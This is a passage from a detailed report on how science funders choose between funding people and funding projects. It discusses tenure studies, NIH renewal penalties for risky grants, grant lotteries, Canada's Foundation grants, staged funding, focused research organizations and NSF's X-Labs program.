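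This is roughly what one would expect if security encouraged risky research, but novelty rose without a sharp break at tenure, so growing experience could also explain it. The number of papers, however, climbed steeply until about the year before tenure, then abruptly leveled off in laboratory sciences and fell in fields such as mathematics and economics. Tripodi and colleagues found no such break among similar scientists in Europe or in US government laboratories.

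Economists don't seem to have become bolder after tenure. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, followed 980 economics and finance professors from five years before tenure to ten years after. Between the second and tenth years after tenure, their total output fell by 15%. They published 35% fewer papers in the top 10% by citations and 35% more in the bottom 10%.

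Brogaard and colleagues conclude that tenured economists took fewer risks. This conclusion doesn't fit the rise in poorly cited papers very well, because safer research should produce fewer failures as well as fewer successes.

| | Highly cited papers | Poorly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if scientists take more risk | More | More |
| Expected if they take less risk | Fewer | Fewer |
| Expected if they put in less effort | Fewer | More |
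| HHMI investigators after appointment | More | More |
| Economists after tenure | Fewer | More |

The economists' results look most like a general decline in quality. Riskier work could also explain them if the new projects were poorly chosen or slow to attract citations. To test for slow citation, Brogaard and colleagues looked only at papers that were at least ten years old, and they found the same decline. They also doubt that committee work and other duties explain it, since a busy professor would presumably drop the least promising projects first.

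Both studies found that professors publish fewer highly cited papers after tenure. They differ on whether professors explore more, perhaps because they measured exploration differently. Brogaard and colleagues looked for new co-authors, new journals and new subject areas, which they defined by journal, and found no increase. Tripodi and colleagues grouped papers into topics by shared references, which can detect smaller moves. A labor economist who switches from minimum wages to immigration but keeps publishing in the same journals might count as exploring in Tripodi's study but not in Brogaard's.

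Tenure also protects a scientist's job without paying for a laboratory. A tenured mathematician can work on a hard problem for ten years with little outside money, but a tenured biologist has to keep winning grants to do the same.

### Renewal

Biologists with NIH grants are usually next evaluated when they apply for renewal. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed about 45% of them. They judged each grant's riskiness from the papers that acknowledged it. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on four measures.

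| Measure | What counted as risky | Lower renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | A paper that later authors cited without citing its references | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Pairs of subject headings new to the investigator | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Standing out | Pairs of subject headings missing from other grants in the same field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

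NIH renewed the riskiest grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often, a relative drop of about 10% to 24%. On the measure of extreme outcomes, NIH renewed about 51% of the safest tenth of grants and 42% of the riskiest tenth. If those rates held for two renewals in a row, 26% of the safest grants would be renewed both times, compared with 18% of the riskiest. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that this gap shrinks in later cycles.

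The researchers adjusted for the investigator's age, past citations and past funding, among other things, but they describe their results as associations, not proof of cause. They couldn't see rejected proposals, so they counted a grant as not renewed even if its holder never applied. They also had to infer risk from the spread of outcomes, so a laboratory whose papers were all highly cited would look cautious even if it had taken big risks that all succeeded.

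The penalty for disruption is smaller than it looks. Most of the 11-point gap arises because the least disruptive grants did much better than average. The most disruptive grants did only about two points worse than those in the middle, and grants at the very top of the scale did better than those just below them.

Novel grants, those whose papers used recently introduced combinations of subject headings, were more likely to win renewal. The increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. The European Research Council's penalty for novel records may not contradict this, because the two studies measured novelty differently. A biologist who adopts a fashionable new technique could count as novel in the NIH study without doing anything reviewers would find strange.

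Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think NIH is too hard on risky projects, though some penalty might be right if many of them are simply bad. First, on most of their measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and novel research, where panels have the least evidence that an idea will fail, although some of these estimates are imprecise. Second, among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often than papers from the safe ones. The two groups should have done about equally well if panels had held them to the same standard, so the difference suggests that panels applied a stricter standard to risky grants. For the measure of extreme outcomes, however, the risky grants' advantage reversed after an adjustment for the grant's earlier output.

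Investigators who changed topic had lower renewal rates even when they had proposed the change in their successful grant application.

NIH renewed about 40% of R01 grants after their first cycle, less than half of HHMI's rate at its first review in the 1990s. But losing an R01 was less serious than losing an HHMI appointment, because many R01 holders had other grants. About 60% of the papers they published during an R01 grant didn't acknowledge it.

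### When reviewers disagree

The penalty may partly come from the way NIH combines its reviewers' opinions. Because it averages their scores, a proposal that everyone likes will beat one that half the panel loves and the other half dismisses. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked each of 313 NIH-funded biomedical scientists to rank the projects in several sets of four. Each project had a real title and abstract, with invented scores from 30 reviewers.

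The scientists cared most about a project's average score, but they also favored projects with more disagreement in their scores. Raising the average by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project, compared with 1.8 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance.

That small preference can change which project gets funded. On a nine-point scale where higher is better, one project averaged 6.5 with little disagreement, and another averaged 6.3 with a lot. NIH's method would put the first at the 63rd percentile of all the projects and the second at about the 50th. Ranking them by the scientists' preferences would move the first down to the 55th percentile and the second up to the 63rd. Carson and colleagues estimate that using these preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions, or about 10% if the funder followed the scientists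 whose research was closest to the proposals.

Those specialists favored projects that split the reviewers more than other scientists did, even though specialists have a reputation for being harsh on unusual ideas in their own field. Tight budgets made people more cautious. In a separate experiment, 250 scientists each picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project that had split the reviewers. When they could add a fifth instead, they showed no preference for such projects.

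The participants weren't spending real money, and the survey may have drawn their attention to the spread of scores by displaying it next to the average. Carson and colleagues also note that no one knows whether proposals that divide reviewers lead to better research.

Members of real panels also discuss proposals with each other. Feliciani and colleagues (2026) found that at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, the penalty for novelty appeared after the panel's discussion. An experiment cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt suggests how this could happen. Reviewers who saw lower scores from colleagues reduced their own by more than reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs. A reviewer who initially likes an unusual proposal may therefore stop supporting it during the discussion.

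### Golden tickets and partial lotteries

Some funders use golden tickets, or wildcards, which let a reviewer pick one proposal per call for direct funding, whatever the other reviewers think. According to Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel*, the aim is to fund exceptional proposals that the usual process might overlook because they are risky, innovative or in a small field. In a partial lottery, the panel still screens the proposals, but the funder draws some of the winners at random from those that pass.

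Suppose five reviewers score two proposals on a ten-point scale. The first gets a 7 from everyone, so its average is 7.0. The second gets 10, 9, 7, 4 and 3, for an average of 6.6. A funder that ranks proposals by average score picks the first. With a golden ticket, the reviewer who gave the 10 can fund the second. In a lottery among all proposals with an average of at least 6.5, both have the same chance. If the threshold is 6.8, the second proposal doesn't enter the draw.

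The case for golden tickets assumes that bad reviews hurt a proposal more than good reviews help it. Carson and colleagues didn't find this among their participants. Replacing a middling score with the worst one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best one helped. But they also cite a study of real proposals in which a single negative review cut the chance of funding from about 55% to 25%, even when the other reviews were good. Both findings could be right, because if only proposals with near-perfect averages win, one bad score can rule a proposal out, and the other reviewers can't score above the top of the scale to make up for it.

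The Novo Nordisk Foundation began a three-year trial of partial lotteries for two types of grant that make up roughly 10% of its research project funding, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. Lene Oddershede, who oversees the process, hoped mainly to reduce bias among reviewers. Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan have also worked with the foundation on an experiment about decision rules. These trials could show whether a lottery changes who wins, but finding out whether the winners do bolder research will take longer. So far, the argument for both rules is based much more on how panels behave than on what the funded scientists discovered.

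Economists disagree more about what grant lotteries should replace than about the lotteries themselves. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) see both advantages and pitfalls in lotteries and put more emphasis on staged grants, in which a funder commits part of the money first and decides on the rest later. Staging limits the money lost on a bad choice, but it requires an early review, which funders should avoid when the aim is exploration, according to Manso's theory. Funders could run trials comparing lotteries with staged grants. The United Kingdom set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 that runs experiments on science funding, and IFP, an American think tank, wants similar units to have the authority to require trials.

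### What scientists say they would do with more freedom

The professors in Myers and Tham's survey could spend their imaginary grant on any research, so the survey didn't test the effect of being free to choose a topic. The best-known figure on that freedom comes from Fast Grants, a program that Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in 2020 to fund COVID-19 researchers quickly. Of the grant recipients they surveyed, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the changes would include more ambitious programs, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed.

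The figure suggests that many scientists feel constrained, but it is weak evidence of what they would achieve without the constraints. The respondents had applied to an unusual program during an emergency, so they were probably more willing than most to change direction. They were also answering people who had already criticized the usual funding system and had just given them money. Their answers didn't commit them to anything, and a scientist who sincerely wants to study something else may still decide, once free to do so, that the current project is too valuable to leave.

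The Fast Grants result is compatible with the tiny effects Myers and Tham found. Their survey varied the length or size of one grant, while the Fast Grants question was about removing every funder's demands at once. A scientist who is waiting for a tenure decision, needs a renewal and has promised results to three funders won't gain much from two more years on one of those grants.

### The pivot penalty

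When scientists do use their freedom to change topics, their new work usually has less impact. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill and colleagues measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. The larger the departure, the less impact the new work had. The same was true of scientists who moved into COVID-19 research during the pandemic, when there were unusually good reasons to switch.

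NIH panels may have some justification for renewing grants less often when their holders changed topics. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that even investigators who won renewal after changing topics published fewer papers in the next cycle. They were learning a new field, and perhaps building new methods and a new team.

Staying on the same topic also has drawbacks. Tripodi and colleagues studied about 5,000 professors who had successfully started a new topic after tenure. In the years after tenure, a larger share of their papers reached the top 5% on the new topics than on the old ones, though both shares were lower than the one for their old topics before tenure. The comparison leaves out anyone who tried to change topics and failed, so it makes changing look better than it is. But it suggests that some scientists change topics because they are running out of good problems on the old one,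 in which case the change shouldn't be judged against their earlier success.

HHMI investigators mostly made small changes in research direction, and their results still took years to surpass those of their peers. A funder that encouraged larger changes and then reviewed scientists after three years would probably see the drawbacks of changing fields before any of the benefits.

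## When is it better to fund projects?

Project grants make the most sense when a funder knows what it wants, when early results show whether the work is succeeding, and when the applicants have no long record to judge. Defenders of project grants also argue that they are easier to justify to the public and fairer to scientists outside the elite. Canada provides good evidence for the fairness argument. It gave seven-year grants to leading health researchers, then closed the program, partly because of who was winning. The program closed before anyone had assessed whether the grants led to better science.

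### Defending a decision in public

Project proposals help a public agency explain to critics why it funded one laboratory and not another. Reviewers compare the aims and methods with published criteria, rejected applicants can learn which part of the plan was weak, and auditors can check later whether the laboratory did the work. Trust in a scientist's judgment is harder to defend to a legislature, even when it is a good reason to fund her.

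This argument depends on how well panels can judge proposals. *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse than average led to 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, so the panels did better than chance. But a reanalysis found that almost all of this predictive ability came from the best 2% of scores. When a successful grant in the top 20% was compared with a less successful one in the same group, the successful grant had the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NIH has usually drawn its funding line within the top 20%. It could therefore use scores to explain why it funded a proposal at the 8th percentile and rejected one at the 15th, but the scores would be little help in predicting which was more likely to succeed.

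Pressure to justify spending can also make agencies cautious. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that governments want results within a political cycle, while breakthroughs usually take longer, so agencies choose projects that will produce results in time. Panel members who fear that modest results will endanger a program focus on what could go wrong. In research Franzoni and Veugelers cite, reviewers gave a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact.

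Scoring forms can add to the problem if they ask for a single impact score, because reviewers may give a small chance of a major discovery the same low score as a near-certain minor result. A funder could fix this while keeping project grants by asking reviewers to score the value of success and the chance of success separately.

A funder of people can be accountable too, although more for its overall record than for each choice. It can publish who won, compare winners with applicants, and check years later what the winners discovered. In Canada, the first two checks helped end the program.

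### Early advantage

If a good record depends on having had money, panels that judge scientists by their records may keep funding the people who won early. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. A panel that judges projects can at least fund a good plan from someone who has never won a grant.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, looked for this effect in 109,624 applications to 14 programs at six funders in four countries. Its paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, reports that 26% of applicants who won an early-career grant won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who were rejected.

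Much of that gap probably existed before the first decision, because winners tend to be stronger applicants. To isolate the effect of winning, the researchers compared the five applicants just above the funding line in each competition with the five just below it. Among these, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers later won a grant. The researchers estimated about a 9% chance that the true difference was zero or negative.

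Winners did better mainly because they applied more often. In the researchers' statistical model, an applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years of a win, compared with 29% after a rejection. Reviewers didn't give past winners higher scores overall. The Luxembourg National Research Fund, one of the six funders, also reported no sign of higher scores in its own data.

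The study is limited evidence against person-based funding because it covered several kinds of grant, including Canada's project grants, and didn't compare person-based with project-based programs. Early advantage can build up even when the funder judges proposals. A panel that judges mainly the applicant's record might make the effect larger, but the study can't show whether it does. The study also followed applicants within only one funder, so it can't distinguish rejected scientists who found money elsewhere from those who gave up.

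Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a much larger effect, with applicants just above the funding line later receiving more than twice as much money as those just below it. That study measured money, while the RoRI figures count people who won at least one more grant, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Scientists who narrowly miss a grant and then reapply have more highly cited papers than those who narrowly won. Some researchers have argued that this is because early rejection makes scientists stronger. RoRI's researchers found the same pattern but think it is probably a selection effect, since rejected scientists may reapply only if their work is going well. When RoRI included everyone, whether or not they reapplied, citations after the first decision were about the same for narrow winners and narrow losers.

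Funders can reduce early advantage without changing what they judge. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* recommends telling rejected applicants how close they came and offering promising ones temporary funding. Luxembourg now gives certificates to applicants whose proposals deserved funding but didn't fit within the budget. NIH's 2026 proposal to withhold scores would make it harder for applicants to know how close they came. One of the study's reviewers suggested shorter grants so that the same budget reaches more people, though scientists would then spend more time applying.

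### Canada's Foundation grants

Canada came close to running a national trial of the two models. In 2014 the federal health research agency, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), began replacing its general grant competition with two programs. Project grants paid for work with a specific purpose and a defined end. Foundation grants supported a research leader's whole program. CIHR's *Message from the President* (2019) describes their aim as giving successful researchers the flexibility to pursue new lines of inquiry while training the next generation. CIHR also hoped the reforms would reduce the work of applying for and reviewing grants.

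The Foundation program initially had 45% of the budget for research that scientists propose themselves. An international panel thought this was too much when overall funding was tight. CIHR (2017) cut that year's allocation from C$200 million to C$125 million, about 22% of the budget for such research. It also stopped accepting early-career applicants, explaining that they had no track record on which to base the size of a grant. Because Foundation holders couldn't apply for project grants, a young scientist who won could also be left for years with a small starting budget. According to CIHR, 28 scientists shared C$81.4 million in the last competition, an average of about C$415,000 a year each for seven years.

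In the first stage of review, the applicant's caliber counted for 75% of the score. Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019), in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, used the split into two programs as a natural experiment, examining almost 24,000 applications from 2011 to 2016. When reviewers focused on the applicant, women had an 8.8% chance of funding and men 12.7%, as The Hospitalist reported. When reviewers focused on the project, women had a 12.1% chance and men 12.9%.

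Applicants chose which program to enter, so the men and women in the Foundation competition may have differed in ways that those in the project competition didn't. The women may also have had shorter publication lists because of earlier disadvantages. Reviewers could then have judged every record by the same standard and still passed the disadvantage on. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite studies from the Netherlands and Belgium that also found that women fared worse when reviewers focused on the investigator.

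CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* compares applicants with winners from 2014 to 2018. Its project figures include the older general competition, and its Foundation figures for women are from before CIHR corrected the gender imbalance.

| Group | Share of Foundation applicants | Share of Foundation winners | Share of project applicants | Share of project winners |
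|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Scientists outside the 15 largest research universities and their affiliates | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Biomedical researchers | 60.3% | 69.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| Clinical researchers | 18.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |

The largest imbalance was between universities. Based on these shares, applicants from outside the big 15 were only about a fifth as likely as those inside to win a Foundation grant, but nearly four-fifths as likely to win a project grant. Foundation winners were also noticeably older than Foundation applicants overall, while project winners were about the same age as project applicants.

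The results conflicted with CIHR's aim of supporting leaders across career stages and all areas of health research. Some of this was predictable, because a program for established leaders will favor older scientists, and many leaders work at large universities.

CIHR corrected the imbalance between men and women by inviting more women to the second stage when necessary. Women then made up 28.1% of applicants and 28.4% of winners, but CIHR didn't want to keep doing this in every competition. A committee that reviewed the program in 2018 recommended keeping it, with about 25% of the budget and changes to the review process. CIHR closed it anyway in April 2019. It cited the imbalances, and said the program hadn't reduced reviewers' workload and didn't fit its return to face-to-face panels.

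Some scientists protested in a joint letter that June. Writing as head of CIHR, Strong (2019) replied in *Message from the President* that the decision was final and that several listed signatories hadn't known their names were on the letter.

The program also started badly, for reasons that had little to do with funding people. The international panel considered the basic design of CIHR's reforms sound but found that the agency had carried them out poorly. CIHR hadn't properly tested its software for matching applications to reviewers, and researchers had lost confidence in the agency.

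CIHR closed the Foundation grant program without anyone having checked whether the grants had produced better research. CIHR's *Operating Support Program Evaluation* (2023) says that evaluating the two new programs' performance beyond publication data "was not possible" because the programs were too new and kept changing. The available publication data, in CIHR's *Selecting the Highest Calibre Health Research Leaders*, cover the seven years before each competition, so they describe the applicants' earlier work rather than the research the grants funded.

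When CIHR decided to close the Foundation program, it was too early to judge whether the grants had led to more breakthroughs. The agency had begun paying them about four years earlier, in the 2015–16 fiscal year. HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, so a program with the same benefits might have shown none by then. The last seven-year grants should have run out in 2026, and researchers could now compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed. Canada's experience is strong evidence that judging people can skew who gets funded, but it provides no evidence on whether funding people leads to more breakthroughs.

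### Many small grants or a few large ones

A funder that makes large awards to people can support fewer scientists. Advocates of spreading money more widely say that nobody can predict where discoveries will come from, and that each additional scientist funded is another chance of making one.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on this question. Nineteen compared grant size with scientific results. In 17, larger grants brought no detectable benefit, worse results, or benefits that shrank above a certain size. The other two found benefits but didn't test whether they shrank for larger grants.

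Returns start to fall at widely different funding levels. At the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns diminished for basic research grants above about $4.5 million. In a South African program of generously funded research chairs, each additional paper cost 22 times as much as one by similar scientists without a chair.

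Most of this research counts papers or average citations, but a funder of breakthroughs cares more about the best few papers. Aagaard and colleagues include one study of highly cited work, covering 6,873 NIH grants for heart research. Larger grants led to more papers in the top 10% by citations, again with diminishing returns. The evidence also comes mostly from North America and biomedicine, and none of the 19 studies assigned grant sizes at random.

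How far a funder should spread its money also depends on how much scientists differ. Suppose that a laboratory's number of top papers grows with the square root of its budget, so four times the money yields twice as many. A funder can give four grants to one star or one each to the star and three ordinary scientists. If an ordinary scientist with one grant produces 1 top paper and the star produces s, the choice is between

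2s and s + 3

The funder should concentrate the money only if the star is more than three times as productive as the others on the same budget. Future HHMI investigators had published only a little over twice as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, though their lead over ordinary scientists would be wider. So the case for concentrating money is strongest for a very small number of people.

The case for concentrating money in fewer, larger grants is also stronger when research needs expensive equipment or a large team, because small grants can't pay for either. Hicks and Katz, two of the scholars in the review, argue that funders already spread money more evenly than differences in output would justify, because policymakers dislike inequality.

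The evidence on grant size is a reason not to copy HHMI's budgets on a large scale, but it isn't really an argument for funding projects over people, because a funder could give small, unrestricted grants to many scientists. Some of the strongest advocates of spreading money want funders to do this. Gordon and Poulin calculated that reviewing proposals at Canada's natural sciences council cost more than giving every qualified researcher a basic grant would.

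### Stopping weak projects early

With a defined project, a funder can also start small and stop if the work goes badly. Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) modeled a version of this in which the funder backs many projects and drops the weak ones early. This is appealing because the funder may learn more from a year of work than from any proposal.

Suppose a funder has $100 million, a full project costs $10 million, and one proposal in ten would lead to a breakthrough if fully funded, but the panel can't tell which. If the funder pays for ten full projects, it can expect one breakthrough. It could instead fund the first year of 30 projects at $2 million each, then use the remaining $40 million to finish five of them at $8 million each.

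| Policy | Projects started | Projects finished | Expected breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund in full from the start | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Staged, first year reveals nothing | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Staged, first year reveals a third of the breakthroughs | 30 | 5 | About 1.0 |
| Staged, first year reveals almost all of them | 30 | 5 | Nearly 3.0 |

On average, three of the 30 projects are future breakthroughs. If the first year gives no clue which ones they are, the funder keeps five projects at random and loses most of the breakthroughs. Staging becomes worthwhile once the funder can recognize more than about one in three of the future breakthroughs after a year.

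This approach works poorly for slow projects. A project that looks like a failure after one year but succeeds after four, as Capecchi's gene targeting might have, would be dropped at the first cut. If more than two-thirds of breakthroughs come from such projects, the funder in the example would do better to fund ten full projects.

Scientists would also adapt by proposing quicker, safer work, as Manso's model predicts when early failure ends funding. The 30 proposals would then include fewer slow breakthroughs, and the funder might never notice, because the projects it received would look promising at the review.

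According to Franzoni and Veugelers, staged funding works best for projects that can start small, test an idea quickly and set clear intermediate goals. They consider such projects the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment and a lot of work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. For example, a laboratory that must buy an $8 million instrument before its first measurement can't give the funder a cheap early test.

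### Program managers and milestones

DARPA, the US defense research agency, has long used staged funding. A program manager, usually a technical specialist on a temporary appointment, sets a goal and pays several teams to pursue it in different ways. The teams agree to milestones, or results due by a certain date. The manager can give more money to teams that meet them and stop or redirect the others. The United States has copied parts of this model for energy research at ARPA-E, as have Britain at ARIA and Germany at SPRIND.

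The manager in this arrangement has much of the freedom that HHMI gives its investigators, while the scientists work on defined projects. Funding rival approaches at the same time also makes failure easier to accept, because the program can succeed even if most of its teams don't. This works only if the approaches would fail for different reasons, which isn't the case if every team depends on the same untested material.

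Unlike a fixed rule, a good manager can tell whether a missed milestone means the idea is wrong or just that the schedule was optimistic. But much of the program's success then depends on one person, and a rejected team may find it harder to challenge a manager's judgment than a panel's scores.

The US National Science Foundation gave its staff similar discretion over small exploratory grants from 1990 to 2006. Program directors chose projects without outside reviewers, and an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, cited by Franzoni and Veugelers, found the program highly successful at producing transformative research. Yet the directors regularly spent only a small part of the money available, and were evidently cautious even without a review panel. Because the grants didn't have DARPA's milestones, the program is better evidence for staff discretion than for funding projects in stages.

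### A clear goal, an early signal, an unproven applicant

A funder can set useful milestones only if it knows what would count as success. If it wants a cheaper battery, it can specify a price and a storage capacity in advance and measure every year how far each team has to go. It can't set targets like these for understanding how memory works, and if it sets milestones anyway, scientists will probably meet them by doing whatever is easiest to finish. Focused research organizations suit goals that can be specified in advance, especially those that need a full-time team.

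The early signal also has to predict the final result. A chemist screening compounds may know within weeks whether any of them work, but a researcher following children into adulthood will have data after a year and no answer. In the second case, reviewers can check each year that the work is under way, but stopping it for lack of findings would waste most of what the funder had already spent.

For applicants without a record, a proposal may be all a panel can judge. CIHR's reason for excluding early-career scientists from its Foundation grants applies to most programs that fund people. But a project grant can make newcomers cautious. In Japan, junior scientists published work that was less novel with competitive grants than with block funding. A funder could ask a newcomer for a plan, use it to judge how well the person thinks, and then let them change it.

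Canada protected early-career scientists in a simpler way. When CIHR closed the Foundation competition to them in 2017, it promised that their share of project grants would match their share of applications.

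## What do focused research organizations and the Arc Institute do differently?

A focused research organization (FRO) begins with one defined goal, such as a much cheaper way to measure proteins, and hires a full-time team to reach it within a few years. The Arc Institute, a private biomedical institute in Palo Alto, California, instead picks scientists, pays for their whole laboratories for eight years at a time and lets them set their own goals. Both models are too new for anyone to know whether they produce more breakthroughs than grants do, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is preparing to spend $1.5 billion on organizations much like FROs.

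### Problems that need a team

Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques, who had both worked on tools for mapping the brain, proposed focused research organizations (FROs) in 2020 to work on problems that neither universities nor companies have much reason to solve. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Correa (2026) places these problems between what academia rewards and what industry will fund.

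Suppose a university laboratory invents a way to measure the proteins in a single cell, but the method is expensive and fails one time in three. Making it cheap and reliable might take a chemist, an instrument engineer and several programmers four years. A doctoral student who spent those years on it would have little to publish, because the original paper already described the idea. A single R01 wouldn't cover the salaries. A company could hire the team but might never earn the money back if its only customers were university laboratories.

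A focused research organization (FRO) pays a team full-time to build a tool and judges the team by whether the tool works. *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* gives the usual lifetime of an FRO as three to seven years. Budgets are typically tens of millions of dollars.

The idea had a successful precedent in the brain science institute that the philanthropist Paul Allen started with $100 million in 2003. Its first goal was an atlas showing where each gene is active in the mouse brain. Correa says the institute's tightly coordinated team did what a series of ordinary grants would not have done, and that later federal brain research relied on the atlas.

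A single team has the greatest advantage over separate laboratories when every part of a tool has to work. If a tool needs four parts, and four laboratories each have a 70% chance of building theirs, the chance that all four succeed is 24% (0.7⁴). A single team can move people to whichever part is going badly. If that raises the chance for each part to 90%, the chance of a working tool rises to 66%.

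Separate grants are better when any one of several approaches would be enough to solve a problem. If four laboratories each try a different approach with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A team that put all its effort into one approach and doubled its chance to 60% would be less likely to succeed.

An FRO is more project-based than an R01 in its commitment to a goal, but less so in how it pursues that goal. An R01 holder who finds something more interesting can often pursue it, as Capecchi did with gene targeting, while an FRO team that did so would be neglecting its job. But the team is usually free to change its methods, staff and spending as long as it keeps the same goal. It therefore avoids the problem with the "specific project" in Azoulay and colleagues' model, where a scientist has to repeat a method that has already failed.

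Most of the risk therefore lies in choosing the goal. In *Building Science Under Real Constraints*, Henry Lee, a co-founder of the FRO Cultivarium, warns that starting a large, coordinated effort before scientists understand a problem can commit them to the wrong way of thinking about it. He considers FROs useful for certain kinds of problems and wants small exploratory groups to have funding too.

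### Convergent Research and its first ten FROs

Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps scientists turn an idea into an FRO, find donors and hire a team. He and Rodriques had aimed their proposal at federal agencies. Correa, who helped promote it, concluded that the agencies weren't ready and that philanthropists would have to try the model first. Correa says that by July 2026 Convergent had launched ten FROs with hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, an average of tens of millions each.

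Two of the earliest focused research organizations, E11 Bio and Cultivarium, started around 2021. E11 Bio wants to make it affordable to map every connection in a mouse brain. The main expense is human labor, because software that traces a neuron through thousands of images makes mistakes that people have to correct. In 2025 E11 Bio described a method that labels neurons with different combinations of proteins, so that the software can check whether two fragments belong to the same cell.

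Cultivarium works on microbes that biologists can't yet grow or genetically modify easily. Most laboratories study a few familiar species, such as *E. coli*, partly because the tools for the others don't exist. Cultivarium has developed sets of DNA parts that let a laboratory simultaneously test many ways of getting new genes into an unfamiliar microbe. This work benefits anyone who studies an unusual species, so no single user would have much reason to pay for it.

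Correa gives three other results from FROs: the largest map yet of which drugs act on which proteins, a global atlas for an ocean-based method of removing carbon dioxide, and a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. If the cost of measuring samples limits a study, that reduction would let a laboratory that could afford 100 samples measure 2,700. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the laboratory could then detect differences about five times smaller.

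These are useful products, but Correa advocates for FROs, and he names no FRO that missed its goal. His examples also don't show what would have happened without the FROs. Another laboratory might have cut the cost of proteomics a year later with ordinary grants, or nobody might have done it for a decade. An outside evaluator would have to ask specialists how likely each advance would have been without the FRO, and check how many laboratories use the results.

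The usual measures of breakthroughs suit FROs poorly. If an FRO develops a cheap protein test that leads to a discovery about Alzheimer's disease, the highly cited paper will probably come from the laboratory that used the test. Counting only the FRO's own papers in the top 1% would therefore miss most of its value. But crediting the FRO with every discovery that used its tool would overstate its value, because scientists could have made some of those discoveries with an older tool.

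The first FROs are now about five years old, so some will soon have to decide what happens to their tools when the original funding ends. A team can start a company, find another nonprofit to take over the work, or publish everything and close. Closing on schedule prevents an organization from continuing after it no longer has a purpose. But software and databases need maintenance, and a laboratory may hesitate to depend on a tool whose developers will soon leave.

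### How a think tank's proposal became NSF X-Labs

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank IFP, designed a government version. In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, he proposed that the White House set up 20 independent research institutions, called X-Labs, where teams would pursue risky basic science. Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year from the existing budgets of NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy. In August 2025 he published a version with 25 labs, *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, which had separate awards for basic science institutes like Arc and for focused nonprofits that build tools, like FROs.

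NSF (2025) announced a similar plan that December under the name Tech Labs, then renamed it X-Labs when it opened the program to applicants in May 2026. Watney's proposal and the NSF program now share a name but differ in length and purpose. The details in the first two columns of the table come from Zhang (2025), *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*.

| | Watney's proposal, August 2025 | NSF's Tech Labs plan, December 2025 | NSF X-Labs, from May 2026 |
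|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 25 | One or two for each of about three topics | Five topics so far, number of labs not fixed |
| Money for each | $10–50 million a year | $10–50 million a year | Up to $1.5 million for planning, then $10–50 million a year |
| Length | Seven years | At least four years | 9–12 months of planning, then two to three years, with possible renewal |
| Work | Exploratory and tool-building research in AI for science | New technologies that others can build on | The same, with a defined mission for each lab |

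The Good Science Project traced NSF's Tech Labs plan to FROs, Watney's work, a proposal for a modern Bell Labs and the many independent institutes that philanthropists have recently founded. An NSF adviser told The Scientist that the plan also drew inspiration from existing organizations that support research teams, such as HHMI's Janelia campus.

NSF has set aside $1.5 billion for X-Labs over ten years, an average of $150 million a year. Watney's 25 labs would have cost at least $250 million a year. If each X-Lab runs for two three-year phases at $10 million to $50 million a year, it will cost $60 million to $300 million, so NSF can afford 5 to 25 of them.

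NSF had not announced any awards by early December 2026, though it had expected to choose teams in the first half of the year. Proposals on the first two topics, scientific instruments and quantum systems, were not due until July, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* page. Proposals on AI for physical systems are due in January 2027, and those on predicting what proteins and genomes do in February. NSF released the fifth topic, energy-efficient computing, in November and scheduled an introductory webinar for January.

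### Independent teams with milestones

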